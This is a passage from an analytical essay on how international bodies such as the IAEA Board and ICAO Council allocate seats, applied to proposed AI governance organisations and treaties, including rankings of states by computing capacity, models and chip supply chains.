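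Both requests formally needed the same majorities, but they fared differently because the industrial states supported China's and opposed or ignored the other. China's amendment still took more than five years to come into force, which suggests that slow ratification is not always a sign of opposition.

### What the 1999 amendment would change

In 1998 Japan proposed a compromise that would add six seats to the IAEA Board. Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, called it a good basis for negotiation but asked for seven. The text that the General Conference adopted on 1 October 1999 adds eight, for a Board of 43 with 18 designated and 25 elected members.

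It would also replace the worldwide ranking with a fixed number of designated seats for each area. The Board would still designate the most advanced states to fill them.

| Area | Designated seats in 2025–26 | Designated seats under the 1999 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America | 1 | 2 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 2 |
| Africa | 1 | 2 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 1 | 2 |
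| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 1 |
| Far East | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 18 |

Each of the five new seats has at least one plausible candidate. Argentina and Brazil could both hold designated seats instead of taking turns. South Korea would be the obvious choice for the third seat in the Far East, and Ukraine would have a strong claim to the second in Eastern Europe. Egypt and Pakistan would be likely candidates in their areas. The amendment would account for most of the shifts in nuclear capability since the 1970s, and again no sitting state would have to lose its seat.

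To enter into force, the amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the members and a list that assigns every member state to one of the eight areas. The Board must adopt the list and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90 per cent of those present and voting. Slovenia, then chairing the Board, proposed this threshold in June 1999 in place of two-thirds. It also proposed requiring consensus within every affected area for any later change to the list.

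Four states could defeat a list if all 35 Board members voted, and nineteen could if 180 states voted in the General Conference. The agency has about twenty Arab members, enough to block any list that placed Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. The condition helped win agreement in 1999, but it postponed the hardest question and gave many more states the power to prevent an answer.

Mayhew asked several governments whether even a draft list existed. Some told him that the subject was too sensitive to address, and others that there were several lists. The condition may also discourage acceptances, since a government has little reason to take an amendment through parliament when a separate dispute could still keep it from taking effect. Even most of the states that belong to no area have not accepted the amendment, although the list would assign them to one.

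In 2005 South Korea warned members that they "should not conduct themselves indefinitely as though there were no agreement". In 2019 the United States still called the amendment the right way to change the Board. By then some governments considered it out of date, and Iran wanted to rethink the Board altogether. Starting again would mean giving up a text that took 22 years to negotiate, with no assurance that a new one would be easier to ratify.

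### China's promotion at ICAO

ICAO also added China to the leading states without removing any of them. The Council recognised the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative in November 1971. China held a seat through Part Two until 2004, when Part One gained an eleventh place and China moved there.

The extra place in Part One came from Part Two, not from the Council's enlargement from 33 to 36. The Assembly had filled the three new seats in the spring of 2003, two in Part Two and one in Part Three, which gave the three parts 10, 13 and 13 seats. At the regular election the next year, the Assembly divided the seats 11, 12 and 13, and China moved from Part Two to Part One.

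China's promotion therefore required only an Assembly decision on how to divide the existing seats, not a new seat or an amendment.

### The four seats of November 2026

ICAO's Council president, Toshiyuki Onuma, said that the Council's latest enlargement would allow "broader representation of States and their priorities", according to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation*. The enlargement was not meant to give a rising air power a seat. ICAO's technical body, the Air Navigation Commission, is gaining two members at the same time.

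The Assembly met in Montréal on 19 and 20 November 2026, alongside a conference on air transport, to fill the four new Council seats. The Council had recommended a single ballot, with candidacies due on the morning of the vote, but many governments had announced theirs earlier. *Ethiopia Emerges as Africa’s sole candidate for ICAO Council seat* (Thome, 2026) reported that Ethiopia was the only African candidate at the start of November.

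Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye won the seats. Türkiye received 133 of the 158 votes, its transport minister said in Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye, Uluslararası Sivil Havacılık Örgütü Konsey üyeliğine seçildi* (2026). A candidate therefore needed 80 votes for a majority. At least 26 fewer states voted than in September 2025, probably because some governments did not think a single election was worth sending a delegation for.

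The winners came from four parts of the world, although the rules did not require this. The Republic of Türkiye Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regarding Türkiye’s Election to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) Council* (2026) presents Türkiye as a European winner. Ethiopia had left the Council only a year earlier. ICAO's published candidate lists for the session show that Türkiye and Indonesia had last stood in 2016 and that Oman had never stood before.

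The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that Russia did not stand. Ukraine's foreign ministry called this a success for efforts to isolate Russia. Russia may have wanted to avoid another defeat, and it would have faced candidates from regions where it says its support is growing.

### A shrinking chance of a seat

Egypt pointed out in 1983 that the IAEA's membership was growing faster than its Board. Egypt's figures for 1957, 1963 and 1973 can be extended to the present.

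| | Board seats | Member states | Share of all members with a seat | Share of non-designated members with a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 60 | 38% | 21% |
| 1963 | 25 | 75 | 33% | 19% |
| 1973 | 34 | 103 | 33% | 24% |
| 2025 | 35 | about 180 | 19% | 13% |
| 2025, if the 1999 amendment were in force | 43 | about 180 | 24% | 15% |

The last column excludes the designated members, which are on the Board by right, and shows the other members' chances of a seat. The 1973 enlargement improved those chances, even though the overall share stayed at a third. By 2025 they had fallen by almost half. If all non-designated members took equal turns of two years, each would start a term about every eight years under the 1973 figures and about every fifteen under the 2025 figures.

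The 1999 amendment would shorten this to thirteen years, a small gain for so much negotiation. The Board would need 59 seats to restore the overall share of 1973.

ICAO has done better since 1990 at keeping its Council in proportion to its membership, mainly because that membership was already large. When it agreed to enlarge the Council from 33 seats, about 20 per cent of its roughly 162 members had a seat. By early 2026 the share had slipped to 19 per cent, and the four new seats raised it to 21. The enlargement therefore did little more than keep up with the growth in membership.

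### Have leading states had to make way?

The history of the IAEA Board and the ICAO Council only partly supports the idea that they adapt by adding seats and rarely remove states that already hold one.

The most advanced states have largely kept their designated seats on the IAEA Board. All ten states that held these seats in 1957 had them again in 2025–26, alongside Germany, China and the Netherlands. Italy is the best example of a state that gained a designated seat as a rising nuclear power and then lost it, though it still returns to the Board through elections.

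The total number of designated seats, however, is still thirteen, as it was in 1957. The IAEA made room for the three newcomers by abolishing the three seats for uranium producers and suppliers of technical assistance. The Board's net gain of twelve seats since 1957 consists entirely of elected seats. The leading nuclear states kept their designated seats, while less powerful states lost theirs and received more elected seats in return.

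ICAO's voters were much more willing to replace leading states in the early decades. Australia, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union won Part One seats in 1974 but had not in 1947. Part One had grown by only two seats, so three of the 1947 winners, Belgium, Mexico and the Netherlands, lost their places. The Council's expansion softened these losses, because a state that left Part One could often win a seat in another part.

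Since 1974, no state has lost a Part One seat because another overtook it in aviation. China gained its seat without displacing another state, and Russia lost its seat because of the war in Ukraine.

India may be the next test of whether the formula changes when power shifts. It has one of the world's largest air travel markets, but it has not stood in Part One since its defeat there in 1956, and it wins a seat in Part Two at each election. The Assembly did not offer Russia's empty seat to India or any other leading air state. In 2028 the Assembly will divide all 40 seats among the three parts for the first time, and it could restore Part One's eleventh seat.

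## Proposed AI bodies and the argument over reserved seats

No international AI body yet has inspectors or binding rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control the chips that train AI systems, placed international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The founders of an AI agency would therefore have no existing seats to work around, whereas India has to find its place in an ICAO Council that negotiators designed in 1944.

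The best-known proposals of 2023 describe what an agency should do but hardly mention who would run it. Several later ones specify seats or votes. One creates a council of only the United States and China, another gives the United States a majority of the votes, and China's organisation has a council of all its members.

### The early calls for an agency

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict the use of a model. The founders did not say which states would belong, who would sit on a board or how it would vote. They wanted people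 around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI, but said they did not yet know how to design such a process.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. Carnegie's researchers expected several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency, and so far they have been right.

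*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project on safety research. It suggests that governments, companies, academics and non-governmental organisations could all take part. This suggestion leaves open which participants would have a vote when they disagreed.

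Robert Trager, who also worked on that paper, and other colleagues used ICAO as a model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their proposed organisation would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each country's regulators enforced the agreed standards, much as ICAO audits national aviation authorities. Participating countries would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A seat on the body setting such standards could matter more than one at ICAO, because a country that failed certification might lose much of its foreign trade.

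### What the United Nations has set up

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose members did not represent governments or employers, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It did not recommend an agency at that stage, though it thought governments might need one with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

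The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer, so the United States and China can each have at most two members, or 5 per cent of the panel, regardless of their lead in AI. A technology seat, by contrast, guarantees a leading state a minimum level of representation.

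That suits a panel that assesses evidence and makes no rules, but the United States still objected. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every government and first met in July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules, as the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) points out.

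Guterres called for stronger measures on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should also agree on common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

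The reports of these speeches mention no council, seats or voting rule. Guterres will not settle such questions, because his term ends on 31 December 2026.

### Two drafts of a ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has been more specific about who should govern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

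An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Scher and colleagues argue that this membership reflects where power over AI lies, and that the parties can change the agreement faster if few governments have to consent. They expect the council to admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". That test is about as vague as the IAEA's "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and the two founding members would have a strong incentive to interpret it narrowly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter version published in May, presents the agreement as one example of what governments could sign.

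A second draft follows the IAEA model much more closely. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council. Five designated seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). The plenary body would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats distributed by region.

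The commentary attached to this draft credits the design to the "NPT's Board of Governors", but the Board belongs to the IAEA, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has none. It also cites the IAEA Statute's places for the most advanced state in each region as a precedent for the ten elected seats, although the outgoing Board fills those places by designation. The commentary states that its writers are not well versed in international law, so these errors are forgivable. The five designated seats depart further from the IAEA model because they have nothing to do with AI. They go to named powers, as the Soviet Union proposed for the IAEA in October 1955, so no rising AI state could ever claim one.

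Each of the fifteen members would have one vote. A simple majority of eight could order a challenge inspection, which is a check at a site where the agency suspects a violation. Appointing or recalling the Director-General would take ten votes, so six members could block it. The five permanent members would be one vote short of blocking it even if they all agreed. They also couldn't stop a meeting by staying away, because the other ten members would make a quorum.

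The council would also control the limits on training. In an emergency the Director-General could tighten them at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the council approved it. Even with a guaranteed seat, the United States could be outvoted and its companies forced to stop training a model.

### Votes in proportion to investment

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, wants an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share secret intelligence,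 and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries could join later, including China, which is not a founding member because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it.

A country would have a seat on the board if it had provided more than 1 per cent of the investment. Nobody would need to judge which states were most advanced, though a poor country could hardly qualify.

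Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and later investors up to 23 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own. With its majority, the United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or choosing the values it should follow, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

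The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits the more important safeguard, the requirement for six founders. If every share counts toward the total, the United States needs another 15 per cent or so for a two-thirds vote, almost exactly what the other founders hold. But companies can buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass a two-thirds vote by itself.

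The project's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Under Intelsat's interim rules, an important decision needed the United States' votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required at least some European support. After sixty days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which could be met without European support. These figures come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author describes as a rough note that relied partly on conversations with language models. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues at greater length for copying Intelsat.

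### China's organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the treaty establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but not the United States. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

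China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the organisation's aims and its headquarters, in Shanghai, but does not explain how members will vote. Magliveras covers the articles on voting. Every member sits on a single Council, so there is no smaller body on which to reserve seats. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and China's vote counts the same as any other member's.

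In an organisation of 29, the quorum would be 20. If only 20 members attended and all of them voted, a decision would need 14 votes, not the 13 that Magliveras calculates, because two-thirds of 20 is more than 13. If all 29 voted, a decision would need 20 votes, so ten members could block it.

China gives up little by accepting equal votes at this stage. The treaty deals with cooperation, shared standards and help for countries with less AI, and doesn't create inspectors who could visit a Chinese laboratory. China also started the organisation and hosts it. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments from a European research institute on Asia, includes a warning that WAICO exists to make China's alternative to "rights-based AI governance" seem normal. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could still set up a smaller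 executive group later. The treaty needs only three ratifications to come into force, and Magliveras worries about what happens if few other states ratify it.

### Would rules fail without the leading states?

The argument for reserving seats on an AI body has three steps. First, rules for advanced AI will fail if the leading states stay outside them. Second, those states will not accept rules from a body that can vote them off. Third, a guaranteed seat is therefore a concession worth making, and a smaller one for the other members than a veto. None of the proposals contains the whole argument, and governments and researchers have objected to each part of it.

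Scher and colleagues give the clearest reasons for the first step. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing more capable AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Their second estimate weakens the case for leaving decisions to the leading states, because it means that a ban also needs the cooperation of states that are well behind today. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of these states to join once the United States and China have agreed, with help from security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. Governments that had no part in writing the rules might be less willing to join than they expect.

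Guterres objects on principle to governance by the leading states. At WAICO's launch he said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In Barbados he argued that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, as EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. An AI-assisted cyberattack or a new pathogen could harm a country that has never trained a large model. The UN advisory body had already found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN.

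Some of those governments also want different things from an AI body. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants at her summit called for shared regional pools of AI chips. These governments might accept limits on the most dangerous systems in return, much as the IAEA combines inspections with help for peaceful nuclear programmes. But a council made up only of the leading states would be unlikely to offer them that bargain.

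Defenders of reserved seats can answer that the leading states need not hold every council seat. The draft treaty with a fifteen-seat council leaves ten seats for election, a larger share than on the IAEA Board. But if all 193 UN members joined, 188 states would compete for those ten seats. If they took equal turns, each would serve one two-year term about every 38 years. A larger council would help, as would a plenary body with real powers. Forethought calls its own proposed founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

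Another difficulty is that companies develop most advanced AI, as Magliveras notes, while the seats would go to governments. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and technology executives reached an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A government that relies on self-regulation could sit on an international council without being able to promise that its companies would follow the council's rules. It could pass a law to bind them, and any serious treaty would have to require one. The first step of the argument holds only if the treaty includes that requirement.

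### Would leading states accept a body that can vote them off?

Researchers tend to assume the second step instead of arguing for it. Scher and colleagues write that an agreement must accommodate the strategic interests of the United States and China. The fifteen-seat draft justifies its five designated seats by saying that the NPT would probably have failed without those powers as "central partners". Both statements are plausible, but neither shows that a leading state would refuse to stand for election.

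The history of ICAO and the IAEA is evidence against the claim. Russia stayed in ICAO after losing its bid for re-election to the Council, and South Africa stayed in the IAEA after losing its designated seat on the Board.

However, an AI body might ask for more than either of them. Airlines need common standards to fly abroad, so a state gains from ICAO's rules even when it has no vote on them. A state that leads in AI would gain much less directly from a limit on its own training runs, and might fear that its rivals were cheating. It would probably insist on being present when the council discussed evidence of violations. This makes the second step more convincing for a body that restricts AI development than for one that agrees on testing methods.

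Inducements other than seats could also attract a reluctant state. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would make access to the latest AI chips conditional on taking part in regulation. Trager and colleagues would use access to markets as an inducement. These measures work best on countries that must buy chips or sell goods abroad, and less well on those that control the supply. Even the United States depends on other countries, though. Forethought suggests that countries essential to the chip industry could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, but admits that such threats now seem far-fetched.

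The more worrying objection is that the leading states may refuse to join even with a guaranteed seat. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A permanent American seat would not have resolved his objection, because he opposed international control itself.

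The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, is also a close precedent. A 1994 agreement on its rules offered a Council seat to the state that had the largest economy when the law of the sea convention came into force, if that state wanted one. That state was the United States, which has never joined the convention despite this offer. Forethought's overview attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting. That explanation is probably too simple, because the convention has also faced determined opponents in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority.

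Intelsat is the best example on the other side. According to the same overview, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control because it wanted the benefits of an international organisation. In return, it had many votes. Forethought concludes that other countries should seek real influence over only a few decisions and leave daily management to the United States, because it might then agree.

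Most of these writers accept that no leading state is likely to sign soon. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist, and both they and Forethought want a text ready in case opinion changes suddenly. A reserved seat could help a government persuade its parliament once it has decided to join, but it is much less likely to win over a government that opposes the whole idea.

### A smaller concession than a veto

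A state with only a reserved seat can be outvoted, so the third step is correct, though incomplete. On an AI body, a veto could let a state block an inspection of its own laboratories, which would defeat much of the purpose.

The proposals differ widely in how much power they would give the United States over ordinary decisions, which are those that do not need a special majority. The table assumes that each member of the two-state council has one vote and that the United States joins WAICO.

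| Proposal | Votes | Could the United States pass a decision alone? | Could it block one alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | One for each of 15 members | No | No |
| WAICO | One for each member state | No | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Two members at first | No | Yes, while there are only two |
| Forethought | According to investment; 52% for the United States | Yes | Yes |

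The two proposals that consider most carefully how to win American consent both give the United States more than a seat. One creates a council of two, in which neither member can be outvoted, so each has a veto in practice. Each new member would weaken that veto unless the council changed its voting rule to preserve it, which is another reason to expect the original two to resist expansion. Forethought's proposal goes further and gives the United States control of most decisions. If both proposals are right about what Washington would demand, a reserved seat with an ordinary vote would be a smaller concession than a veto, but would not be enough to win American consent.

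According to Forethought's overview of voting rules, weighted votes make it easier to attract powerful states, but leave weaker ones more open to exploitation and tend to go with lower compliance. Low compliance would be a serious defect in a body that must stop anyone, anywhere, from training a dangerous model. An intermediate design would give leading states guaranteed seats with one vote each and require a large majority for a few decisions, such as changing the training limit. A group of leading states could then block such a change, but no single state could.

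### Early leaders and later ones

Reserved seats can outlast the reason for them, even when the privilege is modest. The IAEA's designated seats have mostly stayed with the same states since 1957, and AI changes much faster than the nuclear industry. If the American lead over China was only about six months in 2025, a treaty that reserved seats for the states leading when it was signed could be out of date before it came into force.

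Forethought shares the concern about entrenchment, even though its plan heavily favours the United States. It wants an international project to avoid permanent decisions where possible and to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. Entrenchment is a greater danger here than at the IAEA, because a state with privileged access to a superintelligent system might use it to make its position impossible to challenge.

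Negotiators could reduce this risk by setting criteria for the seats instead of naming states, and by reassessing every few years which states qualify. The draft with fifteen seats does the opposite. Forethought's 1 per cent rule is somewhat better because a new investor could gain a board seat without an amendment, but only founders and existing shareholders would decide whether to let it buy in.

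An expiry date would be stronger. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement that governments would have to replace within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could block any replacement it disliked. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent because its members did replace their interim rules, and under the permanent ones important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, with no special requirement for American support.

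## Applying the two formulas to AI

On current data, the United States and China would clearly qualify for seats under both the IAEA and ICAO formulas. The other seats would depend on what negotiators chose to measure. The allocations below are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. They are based on computing capacity, leading models and position in the AI chip supply chain.

### Three ways to rank AI states

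Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, so the capacity of the chips in a country is a rough guide to what developers can do there. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates national shares from customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

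That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. Even if the states in third to tenth place shared all of it, they would average 2.25 per cent each, compared with 72 per cent for the United States. Shares that small are hard to rank reliably, so below China the illustration uses a cruder measure, the number of data centres of any kind. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists fifteen countries, led by the United States (5,427), Germany (529), the United Kingdom (523), China (449), Canada (337), France (322), Australia (314), the Netherlands (298), Russia (251) and Japan (222). Stanford HAI warns that these counts ignore the size and computing capacity of each site. They place Germany and the United Kingdom above China, which is plainly wrong for AI.

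Stanford HAI counts leading models using Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, which researchers choose by hand for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation. In 2025 the United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea five, while Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong produced one each. If Hong Kong's model counts as China's, Stanford HAI's chart covers only six states.

The IAEA Statute counts "the production of source materials" toward being advanced, and chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. The American think tank CNAS (2026) calls chip production a "binding constraint" on the growth of computing capacity this year. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. No single figure measures a state's position in it, so the ranking here is a judgement about which contributions are hardest to replace.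 The United States designs most of the chips. South Korea makes most of the fast memory they need, the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan supplies other equipment and materials. China and Germany come next. Taiwan would be at or near the top if it could join, but its status makes membership doubtful.

### The IAEA procedure with five places and with ten

If the *N* most advanced states came from *k* of the IAEA's eight areas, adding the most advanced state from each of the other areas would make *N* + 8 − *k* designated seats.

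| Indicator | *N* | Most advanced worldwide | Regional places | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 5 | United States, China, Germany, United Kingdom, Canada | Australia, Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa | 10 |
| Computing capacity | 10 | The same five, plus Australia, France, Japan, Netherlands, Russia | Brazil, India, South Africa | 13 |
| Leading models | 5 | United States, China, South Korea, and two of Canada, France and the United Kingdom | Five places, with no listed models to decide them | 10 |
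| Leading models | 10 | United States, China, South Korea, Canada, France, United Kingdom, and four states with no listed model | One to five places, also without evidence | 11 to 15 |
| Chip supply chain | 5 | United States, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan, and China or Germany | Malaysia or Singapore, and four places with no obvious holder | 10 |
| Chip supply chain | 10 | United States, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan, China, Germany, Malaysia, Singapore, and two others | Two to four places with no obvious holder | 12 to 14 |

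South Africa's place under computing capacity is an assumption, since no African country is among Stanford HAI's fifteen.

With ten places, the computing ranking produces exactly the thirteen states that the IAEA Board designated for 2025–26. The match is partly chance, but data centres and nuclear industries both tend to be in large or rich countries with plenty of electricity. It doesn't show that the list suits AI, because the list includes Russia, which has no model on Stanford HAI's chart, and leaves out South Korea, which came third in models and is essential to chip production. South Korea couldn't get in through a regional place either, because China leads the Far East.

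The model count separates the top two states from the rest but does little to rank the others. With five places, Canada, France and the United Kingdom, which have one model each, would compete for the last two, so a single extra model could decide who got in. With ten places, the Board would have to choose four states without any evidence from this indicator, because only six states have a model in the count. Those choices would also affect the number of designated members, which would be fifteen if all four states came from areas that already had a seat and eleven if they came from four new areas.

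Counts for past years can also change. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's total had risen from 15 to 30 in a year, but Stanford HAI found that the number of new models fell in every major area in 2025. The likely explanation is that Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so the earlier figure of 15 was too low. A state could lose a seat by one model and learn a few months later that it had been ahead.

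A drafter who followed the data would probably set *N* at two. The United States and China would then sit with the leaders of the other six areas, making eight designated seats. Canada, Japan and South Korea could not get one, because the United States and China lead their areas. South Africa and Brazil would get seats, although both are well behind those three countries in AI.

India, Brazil and South Africa enter the computing ranking only through regional places, whether *N* is five or ten. Australia and Russia need a regional place only when *N* is five. These places would also be open to challenge. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described Malaysia as on track to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026, but Malaysia is not on Stanford HAI's list of fifteen. Malaysia would replace Australia as the area's leader under CSIS's projection but would fall far short under Stanford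 HAI's list.

India would lose its regional seat if the United Arab Emirates overtook Japan and entered the top ten, because the Emirates would then cover the Middle East and South Asia. Japan would also lose its seat, so the number of designated seats would fall from thirteen to twelve.

### An ICAO-style ballot

A treaty on ICAO's model would require only "adequate representation" for the states of chief importance in AI. Governments would decide whether to stand for election, and no committee would have to rank them.

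The United States and China would surely stand for election. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates would have plausible claims, and Brazil, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore might also try. With ten places, the election would be contested, as ICAO's were in 1947 and 1956. The custom that later made ICAO's Part One predictable took decades to form, and an AI body would start without one.

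An AI body could also adapt ICAO's second ballot, which is for states that provide air navigation facilities. The AI version might be for states that supply chips and chip-making machines, or that pay for shared centres where experts test models. The Netherlands could stand in this ballot without having to claim that it leads in AI. A third ballot could cover the regions.

As at ICAO, a majority could reject any candidate by leaving its name unmarked on the ballot. If all 193 UN members voted, 97 of them could keep out the United States or China. If only 158 voted, as in ICAO's election of November 2026, 79 would be enough.

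The 34 states that signed the treaty for China's AI organisation by the end of July 2026 are far too few to do this alone. The UN's advisory body found that 118 countries were in none of seven major AI initiatives. Those countries would be more than enough, but they have no common policy toward the United States or China. It would probably take a shock comparable to the invasion of Ukraine for so many governments to reject a leading AI state.

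The consequences would be greater than when ICAO rejected Russia. An AI council without the United States would lack the state where 72 per cent of recent computing capacity is located, and would hardly represent the important AI states adequately. The United States would have a good legal argument against the result, but it would need a court or other body with power to review the election, and ICAO's election rules provide none.

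### Taiwan

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes virtually every leading AI chip. Taiwan is outside the UN system, and most governments do not recognise it as a state.

Under its Statute, the IAEA can admit states "whether or not Members of the United Nations" if the Board recommends the applicant and the General Conference approves it, each by a simple majority. But the applicant must be a state, and China would oppose any decision that treated Taiwan as one. A similar clause in an AI treaty would be unlikely to bring Taiwan in, and insisting on Taiwan's admission might keep China out.

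A rule based on official trade figures could miss Taiwan. In the data behind the website World Trade Atlas, Taiwan appears under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). That category was the largest exporter of integrated circuits in 2024, with 23.9 per cent, followed by China with 17.6 per cent and South Korea with 17.2 per cent.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether China could count Taiwan's output as its own. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* puts China's share of a broad group of AI-related exports at 18 per cent, Taiwan's at 12 and Hong Kong's at 11, for a total of 41 per cent. China already leads on these figures, but in advanced chips, adding Taiwan's output would move it from a middling position to a dominant one. The United States would not accept counting Taiwan's output as China's, since Beijing doesn't control the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

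The simplest solution would be to leave Taiwan's output out of the ranking and give Taiwan a role without a seat. IAEA inspectors already check nuclear facilities in Taiwan, although it is not a member, and Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory. An arrangement like either of these might let an AI agency trace chips from the factory, but Taiwan would have no say over rules that affected its most important industry.

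### The Netherlands

The Netherlands, by contrast, can join, but its strength lies in one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Stanford HAI credits Europe with only two notable models in 2025, one French and one British. The Netherlands would therefore fail a test based on models but rank in the top five on one based on chips.

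This is close to Belgium's argument in 1956 that the atomic agency could not work without uranium producers. The Dutch case is stronger in one respect, because other countries could find uranium but nobody has yet copied ASML's machines. If the treaty aimed to limit the number of advanced chips, Dutch cooperation would matter more than that of most countries with a few good models.

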